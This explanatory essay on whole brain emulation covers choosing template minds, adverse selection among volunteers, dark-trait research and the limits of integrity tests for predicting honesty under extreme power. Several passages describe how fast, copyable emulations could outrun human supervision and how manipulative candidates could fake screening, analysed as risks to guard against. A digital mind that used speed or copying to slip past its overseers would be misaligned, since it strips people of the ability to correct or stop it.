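# Choosing Whose Minds to Emulate, and Whether Emulated People Could Be Trusted with Power

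## Why does it matter whose mind is emulated?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as computer software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in very fine detail, reconstruct how its cells connect and respond to one another, and run the reconstruction on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body. The running program is called an *emulation*, and the person whose brain was scanned is its *template*. If the method worked, the emulation would have the template's memories and habits and would act as the template would, so its character, unlike that of most software, would come from a particular person.

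In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap setting out the technical requirements for brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which surveys progress since then, keeps the roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

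The difference matters for trust because anyone who chooses to emulate someone because she is honest wants that honesty to hold in situations she never faced. An imitation fitted to her past behavior gives little reason to expect that it will.

### From a brain to a running program

Researchers would first record the activity of individual neurons in the living brain, using implanted electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up under a microscope as cells fire (ordinary scans from outside the skull are far too coarse). They would then map the wiring, which with present methods destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons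 connect to which. Modellers turn the map into equations, adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the recorded activity, and test it against recordings they held back and against the original's behaviour.

No emulation of a human or a mouse exists. As of late 2026, researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, describes the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord as the largest brain map to date. In people, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have not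 emulated it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews with brain researchers at MIT, Davy Deng concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Forecasts for a full map of the mouse brain differ. The McGovern article gives 10 to 15 years, while Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that recent advances open a path to one in about five years for $100 million. Forecasts for human emulation differ less. Schons expects it within the next few decades but not the next few years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave a timescale of a few decades, and said full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish were possible in three to eight years.

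The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported on Eon Systems, which joined a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than that headline. The model treats each neuron as a very simple unit. Separate controllers that aren't based on the fly's wiring produce the leg movements, and the team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should steer the body. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A fly demonstration can leave these for later, but in a person they would be much of what we mean by character, because they govern how she changes with experience and how she behaves when tired or afraid.

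A similar doubt applies to a Stanford plan that The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described in November. Scientists there intend to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. Such a model could accurately predict what a brain does without reproducing the causes, which would make it a simulation.

The choice of template matters only if the emulation would resemble that person closely enough for her character to predict its conduct. No experiment has yet tested whether it would. Jeffrey Brown, another of the McGovern Institute interviewees, says the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means for a copy, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their survey.

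### Copying, speed and saved states

Suppose the assumption holds. An emulation would still be one human mind, with a human mind's limits. Its leverage would come from being software.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon explains that the first digital mind is hard to make, but each later one takes only as long as copying a file. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is software with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) If enough computers were already available, the number of such minds could go from one to billions very quickly, though the earliest human emulations might each need something like a whole data centre. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that copies would diverge as they interacted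 with one another. All the copies of one template form a *lineage*, and whether its members would stay loyal to each other is an open question.

Copying changes the consequences of choosing the wrong person. Suppose that one in a hundred candidates who pass every check would abuse a position of power. An organisation that hires a hundred different people should expect one abuser, working among ninety-nine colleagues who might notice and object. An organisation that runs a hundred copies of a single candidate should also expect one abuser on average, but it has a 99% chance of getting none and a 1% chance of giving all hundred posts to the same abuser. Audits, juries and second signatures work because the second person may differ from the first, and copies of the same person differ little at first.

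Speed is the next source of leverage. A biological brain runs at the pace of its cells, while an emulation would run at whatever pace the hardware allowed. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year would be 1,000 years of *subjective time*, meaning time as the emulation lives it. Salamon works an example from the atomic bomb, where the United States was, by her count, four years ahead of the next country. Imagine a similar race to build advanced AI, in which the leader obtains emulations first and has enough computers to run them at 1,000 times speed. The leader's advantage in subjective time is the calendar lead multiplied by the speed:

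4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years.

She also mentions a speedup of 100 times, which turns the same lead into 400. She suggests using this time to design more careful safety measures before the rival catches up.

The value of the 4,000 years would depend on the work. Reasoning, writing and programming would speed up with the thinker, but growing a cell culture or building a factory would not. Computers would also seem slower to a faster mind, as Salamon notes: an hour-long calculation would seem to the emulation to take about six weeks. A hundred emulations could do 400,000 years of labour between them, but a task whose steps must follow one another would still get only 4,000 years. The example also assumes hardware that could run a human brain at such speeds, which nobody has shown to be possible.

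Such speed would make emulations hard to supervise. A board of ordinary people that met every three months would check on them once every 250 subjective years. A government that needed a month to notice a problem and respond would leave them more than eighty subjective years before it acted. Copying would widen the imbalance. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, warns that even a single uploaded brain could turn into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". Speed would also take the template's mind far beyond any record of human behaviour, since friends and employers can describe how she acted over only a few decades, and no one has ever observed a human mind for 200 years.

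An operator can also store a snapshot of an emulation, called a *saved state*, and start any number of identical copies from it. A *reset* replaces a running emulation with a fresh copy from an earlier snapshot. Salamon imagines somebody who saves herself at a moment of peak productivity and, when her productivity fades, restarts from that snapshot. An operator could also test a person, reset her and test her again, until her behaviour in a given role became far more predictable than that of any ordinary employee. Salamon adds, half joking, that "Big Brother" could use resets to keep a person's goals from changing.

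Restarting from a snapshot keeps an emulation fresh, but the restored copy remembers nothing that happened after the snapshot was taken. One emulation could live through all 4,000 years, and might change so much that her friends would not recognise her. Alternatively, a thousand copies could live four years each, one after another, all starting from the same snapshot and reading the notes the last one left. These short-lived copies would stay close to the template, but they would depend completely on whoever kept the snapshot and could edit the notes.

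### The emulation-first idea

Some researchers have proposed developing emulations before other very capable AI arrives, so that emulated people, who would have a great deal of subjective time, could work on making that AI safe. Salamon argues that emulation could only be a temporary stage, since emulated researchers could go on to design AI faster than biological ones. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford, the strategy is attractive because software built directly on human brains might share human aims from the start. The same report says the strategy depends on three conditions: other AI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up significantly, and the hurry must not create other risks or ethical problems.

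Human aims vary widely, however. *Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts inherited motives as a possible advantage, but notes that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel" and that it isn't clear the motives would last in a setting as strange as a computer. If the first emulations came from five people, any motives they inherited would be those of five people, shared by many copies running at high speed.

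### Three ways trust can fail

A government might put a lineage of emulations to work designing a powerful AI, then discover some months later that they have built it to serve a small group instead of the public. The harm is the same whatever the cause, but it could have come about in three quite different ways.

Suppose the person scanned wanted power and hid this from those who chose her. An accurate scan would carry that desire into the emulation. The failure would be in the selection, and the time to prevent it would be before the scan, when somebody decided who could volunteer and what evidence of character to require.

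Suppose power changed a good person. She was honest when she was scanned and would have passed any fair test. Her copies then spent fifty subjective years with nobody of equal standing to contradict them, and gradually came to regard public consent as a formality. Better screening might have favoured someone more resistant to this, but it could not have exposed an intention she did not yet have. The relevant evidence is how people behave after they gain power, and the natural remedies are limits on how much power they hold and for how long.

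*Someone else controlled the emulation.* The *controller* is the person or organisation that owns or commands the scanners, saved states and computers. A controller could decide what the emulations saw, delete the copies that refused an order and keep running the one that agreed. The emulated person might be decent and believe throughout that she was serving the public. However carefully the selectors had studied her, they should have studied the controller instead.

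A real case could mix all three causes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another or may make it worse. For example, replacing every emulation once a month with a fresh copy of the original would undo most of what power had done to a good person. It would not help if the template was already bad when scanned, because each reset would bring back the same flaw. It would also require somebody to hold the saved states and decide when to use them, and a bad controller would want that authority. Giving the emulations ownership of their own saved states and computers would take that authority away from the controller, but then no outsider could stop a lineage that had always been bad or had become bad.

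## Who would volunteer to be emulated first?

People who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. The insurer can't see what they know about their own health, so its customers turn out sicker than average. Economists call this *adverse selection*. It can also happen with jobs, when a role tends to attract the people least suited to it. The problem could be severe for a project looking for the first person to emulate, because it would be making an extreme offer to a few people who knew far more about their own motives than the selectors did.

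Much of the research on this worry measures the *dark traits*: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Machiavellianism is a readiness to deceive people, manipulate them and treat them as tools. Narcissism combines a grand view of oneself with little empathy and anger at any slight. Psychopathy is callousness and impulsiveness, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and a person can score high on a questionnaire without having a disorder. Psychologists call the first three the "dark triad", and many studies leave sadism out.

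### Volunteering for a scan that kills

The first human scans would probably destroy the brain, as current mapping methods do. Whoever went first would give up their biological life for a procedure that might not work. Most people would refuse, however good their character, and those who accepted would be unusually tolerant of risk. Risk tolerance is a bad trait to select for if the emulations' job is to handle a dangerous technology slowly and carefully.

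A similar selection effect could operate after the scan. Emulations might try to become more intelligent by making random changes to copies of their own brains and keeping the copies that did best. Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so this would create many damaged people. Emulations who found that horrifying wouldn't do it, so any gains in intelligence would go to those who minded least.

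A weaker effect might work in the opposite direction. Many of the people now interested in emulation also worry about AI safety, and if that were still true when the technology arrived, the volunteers would include an unusual number of cautious people. But while people who worry about advanced AI have often thought about emulation and find it appealing, those who simply want to live on in a computer may never have thought about AI safety.

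A project could avoid asking anyone to risk death by scanning people who had already died. Cryonics organisations store bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. Scanning one of these brains would also avoid the legal and moral trouble of cutting up a living volunteer. The candidates would still be self-selected, since people who arrange their own preservation are a small and unusual group. Selectors couldn't interview or test them, and in most cases nobody would have recorded their neurons firing while they were alive, which modellers would want for checking the emulation. A terminally ill volunteer would be a compromise, since she would give up months instead of decades and the selectors could still meet her.

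### Who approves of emulation?

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested whether people with dark traits approve more of emulation, which the paper calls mind upload. They recruited 1,043 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,007 after removing those who failed attention checks, answered too fast or weren't native English speakers. Each respondent rated statements from a dark triad questionnaire, such as "Most people can be manipulated", answered questions about disgust, and judged twelve moral dilemmas, most about killing or injuring one person to save others.

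The respondents then read a story set in 2050. Henry Willington, a neuroscientist, injects himself with tiny machines that copy his brain cells into a computer one at a time and take over the work of each copied cell. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. After reading the story, the respondents answered nine questions about whether he had acted rightly.

Approval of Willington's decision had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.15 with psychopathy and −0.01 with narcissism. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict it at all.) Differences in Machiavellianism therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in approval (0.18 squared). Approval correlated more strongly with two other measures, rising with willingness to sacrifice one person for several (0.26) and falling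 with sensitivity to sexual disgust (−0.32).

Laakasuo and colleagues originally set out to test psychopathy. Before collecting any data, they publicly registered their expectation that it would predict approval even after they allowed for disgust and for the answers to the dilemmas. A weak link did appear in the registered model, but it stopped being statistically significant once they removed another link that had shown no clear effect. In an analysis they label exploratory, they then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and found a stronger link and a model that fitted the data better. Trying a second trait after the first disappoints gives researchers an extra chance of finding a link by luck. However, Machiavellianism was still the only one of the three traits that predicted approval when they entered all of them together, though those larger models fitted the data less well. Their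 explanation is that impulsive people care little for a technology whose rewards are distant, while patient schemers care a lot. This is plausible, but they came to it after seeing the results.

A bigger problem is that the study measured moral approval, not willingness to volunteer, and people can approve of a procedure they would not undergo themselves. In the story, Willington skips the permits for human experimentation because they would take too long, and the questions include whether the law should allow what he did and whether he deserves punishment. That detail alone might produce the correlation, because people high in Machiavellianism may be more relaxed about broken rules.

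*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) reports further answers from the same 1,007 people, so it is not a replication. Respondents who thought that nothing of a person survives death rated Willington's decision 4.58 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. Approval was also lower among people who felt that their own existence mattered. That correlation was −0.19, about as strong as the one for Machiavellianism. The paper also cites the group's 2018 finding that people who fear death more approve more. Someone drawn to emulation might therefore be a manipulator, but might equally be a science-fiction reader with no religion and a strong fear of dying, and these surveys give no reason to think the manipulator is more typical.

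### How much could a weak correlation matter?

A correlation of 0.18 would hardly matter if a project took half of the people who came forward, but it would probably take only a few of the keenest. Assume, without any direct evidence, that willingness to be scanned correlates with Machiavellianism at the same 0.18, and that both follow a bell curve. The keenest 1% of people are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in willingness. (The standard deviation is the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average.) Their average Machiavellianism is then

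0.18 × 2.67 ≈ 0.48 standard deviations above the mean.

About 2.3% of the whole population scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a pool whose average is 0.48 standard deviations higher, about 6% of people score above that same threshold. The table gives this share for other pools, along with the chance that at least one of five templates drawn at random from each pool would score above the threshold.

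| Pool | Average Machiavellianism, in standard deviations | Share above +2 | Chance of at least one such person among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0 | 2.3% | 11% |
| Keenest 10% | 0.32 | 4.4% | 20% |
| Keenest 1% | 0.48 | 6% | 27% |
| Keenest 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 | 10% | 39% |

Even in the keenest group, nine in ten people fall below the line, and a score above it means that someone is unusually manipulative, not that they would become a dictator. In an ordinary office, having 6% of people above the line instead of 2.3% would be a nuisance. It's more serious when choosing templates, because copies of one badly chosen person could fill hundreds of posts. The answer depends heavily on a correlation that nobody has measured. If the correlation were 0.4, about 16% of the keenest 1% would be above the line, and if it were zero, volunteers would be no worse than anyone else.

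### Volunteers for a prison

Better evidence comes from people who apply for roles that exist, or that they believe exist. The best-known case is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Craig Haney, Curtis Banks and Philip Zimbardo advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. From the 75 who replied, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They had planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks, but stopped after six days because the guards had become so cruel. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can lead good people to do evil.

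In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007, titled *Let's Go Directly to Jail!* in manuscript), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the experiment's advertisement had attracted an unusual group. They ran it again in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, with the pay raised to $70 for inflation, and ran a second version that left out the words "of prison life". They rejected applicants who reported mental health problems, criminal convictions or repeated fighting and stealing, or whose close relatives had a history of mental illness or crime. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other.

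The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and support for some groups dominating others, and lower on empathy and altruism. On Machiavellianism, for example, they averaged 59.7, compared with 54.3 for the other volunteers, on a scale from 20 to 100. Three words in an advertisement had changed who applied, although the pay was the same. The difference remained after the researchers had removed everyone with an obviously bad record, so checking police and medical files would not have been enough to eliminate it.

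The gap was only moderate, though. Using all seven traits, Carnahan and McFarland could tell which advertisement a man had answered 80% of the time, but always guessing the plain study would have been right 67% of the time. They identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers. They also never ran a mock prison, so they couldn't tell whether these volunteers would have treated prisoners worse than the other men would have. In the original experiment, personality scores did not predict how harshly a guard behaved.

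Later work has weakened Zimbardo's conclusion in another way. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, argue that a role seldom makes people cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a noble cause. Archive recordings of the experimenters' instructions, described in Scientific American, suggest that giving someone the part of a guard was not enough to make them cruel. The cruelty at Stanford therefore can't be blamed on the volunteers alone or on the role alone, though none of this shows that the volunteers had good character.

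Recruits can also affect each other. The British Psychological Society quotes the published version's suggestion that people with similar characters may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". Five templates who all answered the same advertisement might do the same, even before anyone copied them.

### Who wants to work for the government?

Government jobs are a closer comparison than a mock prison because they give people lasting power over others. Researchers have also measured the honesty of would-be officials by testing whether they cheat when they can do so safely.

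Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number from one to six, saw a die roll on the screen, and then reported which number he or she had thought of. Every match earned two kroner, about 33 US cents. Nobody could ever prove that a particular student had lied, but each student played forty rounds, and an honest player should guess right about one time in six. From the number of matches a student reported, the researchers estimated how often that student cheated:

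cheat rate = 6/5 × (matches ÷ 40 − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 matches, for instance, has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Luck makes the estimate rough for any one person but averages out over a group. Barfort and colleagues estimated that 14% to 17% of the students hardly ever cheated and 17% to 23% cheated practically every time.

Honest students were more likely to want government work. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) found something similar in Germany, where they had police applicants play a game in which one player hands money to another and trusts him to return a fair share. The applicants returned more than people who hadn't applied.

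In India, by contrast, *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that university students who cheated on a similar dice task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among real government workers, which is some evidence that a small-stakes game can measure dishonesty that matters outside the experiment. Choosing the most able applicants would not have made the pool more honest, and Barfort and colleagues likewise found no relation between honesty and school grades in Denmark. A project that chose scientists only for their brilliance would therefore do nothing to select for honesty. Barfort and colleagues also report that an earlier study in Indonesia found no link between taking or offering bribes in an experimental game and wanting a public job.

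The most likely reason for the difference is what government jobs offer in each country. Danish public administration pays less than private work, and officials rarely take the opportunities they have for corruption. The students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in government, while those who gave more of a small gift to charity cheated less and were more interested. When the researchers asked the students to choose between jobs at hypothetical salaries, raising public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. In India, Hanna and Wang found that the less generous students leaned towards government. Where bribery is common, a government post may appeal to the same kind of people who would go into finance in Denmark. However, controlling for both generosity and concern about pay removed only about 30% of the Danish link between honesty and interest in government.

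National differences in honesty make the evidence harder to interpret. Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, played five rounds of the dice game with 1,091 male students in ten countries, all of whom wanted public jobs. The cheat rate ran from 26% in Britain to 81% in Egypt and was generally higher in countries that experts rate as more corrupt. Because the study left out students who wanted private jobs, its figures can't show whether government attracted the more or less honest people in each country. Singapore is an exception, with a cheat rate of 64% and one of the cleanest governments in the world. The sample there was only 74 students, but the result is at least a hint that a state can keep corruption low without unusually honest recruits.

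### Changing the offer

If what a project offers affects how trustworthy its volunteers are, it might get better volunteers by changing the offer. Endless life, thousands of copies and a hand in shaping the future would appeal most to someone who wanted to rule. The project could instead offer a fixed term of closely supervised research, with no property and no authority over anyone. That might deter such people, much as low pay keeps some people motivated by money out of Danish ministries.

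Such terms would screen candidates only if the candidates believed they would be enforced. An ambitious candidate might think that no board of ordinary humans could keep supervising a lineage running at 1,000 times human speed, and so agree to any terms. Harsh terms could also deter sensible people who already have good lives, leaving the reckless and the fanatical.

### Nominating or drafting people

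Another approach is to seek out only people who haven't applied, but somebody still has to choose them. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, replied to criticism from Haney and Zimbardo partly by noting that selection by others also depends on personal dispositions. Nominators can easily mistake a dark trait for a qualification. For example, the questionnaire that Laakasuo and colleagues used counts agreement with "People see me as a natural leader" towards narcissism.

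A volunteer's experience can also mislead the people doing the choosing. After American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, their company commander testified that two of the ringleaders had asked to work in the high-security block because they worked in prisons at home. He had no such experience, so he agreed. He heard only after the abuse that one of them had lost an earlier prison job for similar conduct.

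Nominees must also agree to be emulated, which reintroduces self-selection, especially if few accept. If acceptance correlates with Machiavellianism at 0.18 and half of the nominees accept, those who accept will average only 0.14 standard deviations higher in Machiavellianism than the nominees as a whole. If one in twenty accepts, the difference is 0.37, about three-quarters of the 0.48 for the keenest 1%. A project that relied on nominations would therefore want to make an offer that most decent people could accept, and they are unlikely to accept a scan that kills a healthy person. Preserved or dying people might accept more readily, and so might anyone if engineers learned to scan a brain without destroying it.

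A draft would eliminate self-selection only if nobody could refuse. But a government that forced a healthy citizen into a destructive scan would be killing her, and her emulation would have good reason to hate the people who ordered it. If people could refuse, a draft or a lottery would have the same weakness as nomination, because the people scanned would still be those who agreed to it.

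## Can tests predict who will stay honest with extreme power?

Any method of recruiting candidates would probably bring in a few people whom nobody should copy, and the selectors would need to find them before the scan. Employers, police forces and security agencies have a smaller version of this problem, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well these organizations' screening methods work.

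### What a screen would have to measure

Selectors would want to know whether a candidate tells the truth when she could gain by lying, cares about people who can do nothing for her, stays steady under strain, and would give up power when her term ended.

*Integrity tests* are questionnaires that employers use to predict which applicants will steal or break rules. Overt tests ask applicants directly about their attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about what they have stolen. Personality-based tests ask about traits such as reliability and sociability instead, which hides the purpose of the test. *The Nomological Net of the HEXACO Model of Personality* describes a model that sorts differences between people into six broad traits, one of which is measured by the *honesty-humility* scale. High scorers say they dislike manipulating others and care little for wealth or status. Dark-trait scales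 measure roughly the opposite, and ordinary personality questionnaires cover emotional stability.

All of these depend on what candidates choose to say about themselves. Selectors could also check a candidate's past and question people who know her. In the United States, for example, investigators for a top-secret security clearance interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph.

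None of these instruments measures willingness to give up power. The best evidence would be a candidate's history, such as having left a powerful post on time when she could have stayed. But few people have held such a post, and a project that required this experience would be choosing among people who had once wanted power.

### How well do integrity tests work?

Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and later behaviour the test's *validity*. The most optimistic figures come from *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), which pooled 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. Their earlier report for the US Defense Department's personnel security researchers, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), gives more detail.

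Much of that data came from the companies that sell the tests, so Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, ran a new analysis of 104 studies that met professional standards, about half of them by test publishers. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that a common statistical adjustment had inflated the validity estimates for many hiring methods, including integrity tests. The table compares the main estimates.

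| What the scores predicted | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Misconduct that workers confessed | 0.58 | 0.42 | – |
| Misconduct in records or other people's reports | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.15 | – |
| Theft alone, among applicants, from outside evidence | 0.13 | – | – |

"Misconduct" here covers theft, absenteeism, lateness, drug use, violence and other rule-breaking at work.

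The first two teams mostly disagree about which studies should count. Ones and her co-authors objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the newer analysis used only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards. They had also found that the average validity for job performance was 0.27 in test publishers' studies and 0.12 in everyone else's. Publishers may run better studies or be slower to release disappointing ones, but a project with no financial interest in the tests should plan on the lower figure.

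The gap between confessions and records matters more for choosing templates than for hiring ordinary workers. In a study that relies on confessions, people take the test and then report their own misconduct. A consistent liar appears honest on both, so the study wrongly counts her as a success for the test. Records miss many thefts, which lowers the correlation. The true correlation for ordinary workers probably lies between the two figures. But people selecting templates most need to catch consistent liars, and a study based on confessions can't measure how often the test misses them.

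The 2022 argument concerns *range restriction*. Suppose a test correlates at 0.32 with misconduct among all applicants, but the employer hires only people with good scores, so employees' scores vary half as much. A study of those employees would find a correlation of only about 0.17, because the people who would have shown the difference never got the job. Researchers therefore adjust such correlations upwards. In a follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues explain that the size of the adjustment generally came from studies that had tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired by other means. The range of their scores had hardly narrowed, so the large adjustment made the test look better than it was. Oh, Le and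 Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice not to adjust correlations from such studies.

Even the revised validity of 0.31 is an average across very different settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the validity would be below 0.05, which is close to useless. A project couldn't know in advance whether its setting was one of these.

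More recent syntheses have looked at personality in general. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) combined 46 articles covering more than 850,000 people and found that the pattern of someone's traits predicted misconduct better than their overall level. A selector who just added up good traits would therefore lose useful information. Pletzer and colleagues (2020) found something similar within honesty-humility, whose parts differ in how well they predict misconduct at work, a difference that is lost in the total score. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, January 2026) describes another meta-analysis, which linked psychopathic traits to worse performance and more misconduct. These studies support the idea that character matters at work, but they are all about employees.

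### From shop workers to people with extreme power

A shop worker who steals risks her job for a little money, while an emulation in charge of its own saved states might be able to take almost anything, with no one able to stop it. There are specific reasons to doubt that a test of the worker's honesty would also measure the emulation's.

The most worrying reason for doubt is that the tests may measure conscientiousness, meaning carefulness and dependability. Ones and colleagues, the researchers most confident in the tests, suspected this because overt tests predicted general disruption better than they predicted theft. A conscientious person arrives on time, follows procedures and rarely loses her temper, and so would a patient schemer waiting for a better opportunity than stealing from the till. The schemer could score very well because of the same self-discipline that would make her dangerous.

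Another reason is that most of the evidence comes from modest jobs. Of the 143 correlations with misconduct for which Ones and colleagues could identify the job, only 21 came from highly complex work. They had expected the tests to do worse there because people in such jobs might be better at deceiving the tester. Instead, the average validity was 0.68, higher than in simpler jobs. They guessed that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more chances to misbehave, which makes it easier to tell honest and dishonest people apart. If so, a test might predict conduct better as power increased. But the result rests on 2,246 people and includes misconduct that workers confessed. Employers could also still dismiss these people, and courts could punish them.

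Sackett and colleagues (2023) found that the most valid hiring methods tend to be those closest to the job itself. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, had the highest average validity, at 0.42. They concluded that a sample of the work is usually a better guide than evidence of a general trait. Selectors could test a template on samples of many of her duties, but they could not give her a sample of extreme power before a scan.

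Nobody has ever calculated a test's validity for predicting who will stay honest with extreme power, and every figure in the table measures something else. Calculating it would require a large group of people who had taken the test and then held nearly unlimited power, including some who abused it.

### Candidates who know how to pass

Someone who wanted to become a template would have a strong reason to lie on the tests, and many of the desirable answers are easy to guess. Even applicants for ordinary jobs seem to distort their answers. Ones and colleagues found that scores on overt tests correlated at 0.99 with the misconduct that current employees admitted, but at only 0.46 among applicants, and suggested that applicants were less willing to admit bad behaviour. Employers can warn applicants against faking, but Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025) reviewed such warnings in *Comparing the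 Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* and noted that their effectiveness varies between studies. A warning is least likely to deter a candidate who knows that the test can't catch her.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider this kind of candidate the main danger. They use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the dark traits, and argue that projects should screen the first emulations for malevolence because they would have so much power. Unlike human births, emulations will be selected, so a good screen could make malevolence much rarer among them than it has ever been among people. They add that competition between emulations might later undo this.

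The screen would need to work on people whom psychologists seldom study. Althaus and Baumann point out that people are usually diagnosed with psychopathy or a related disorder only after they commit a crime or suffer enough to seek help. A malevolent person with good self-control may do neither. Robert Hare's revised checklist, a standard 20-item measure of psychopathy, combines two groups of traits. One includes cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt. The other includes impulsiveness, angry outbursts and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. Because their low scores on the second group reduce their totals, a selector who rejected candidates by total score could let these more dangerous people through.

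Ratings by former colleagues are harder to fake than a questionnaire, but a manipulator may have charmed her colleagues too, or may bribe or persuade them to lie. Experienced judges of people also get fooled. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Winston Churchill, who knew how badly that had ended, still said, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin", and Harry Truman also thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann admit that leaders may say such things for diplomatic reasons, so the quotations are weak evidence of what they believed. Background checks seem more promising, because it is harder to falsify a thirty-year record than to prepare for an interview, but they miss conduct that left no trace.

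Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that candidates can't manipulate. A brain scan might show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when they see another person in pain. Such a measure could also help when people already suspect someone. Many people suspected Hitler and Stalin early on, but accusing them was dangerous, and without objective evidence the accusations were easy to dismiss as slander. A test that people trusted could make such private suspicions common knowledge.

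No existing test can predict who will stay honest with extreme power. To build one, researchers would need brain scans of people they already knew to be malevolent, and most of those available would be people careless enough to get caught. Later proposals add other bodily signals, such as how far the pupils widen at distressing pictures or how strongly someone blinks when startled. They also add covert tests like those some police forces use, in which an officer unknowingly faces a staged temptation. All these measures are noisy, and those that are hard to fake tend to be less informative about any one person than an ordinary questionnaire, even though people can lie on the questionnaire. Combining several measures would help if their errors were unrelated, but it isn't clear that they are.

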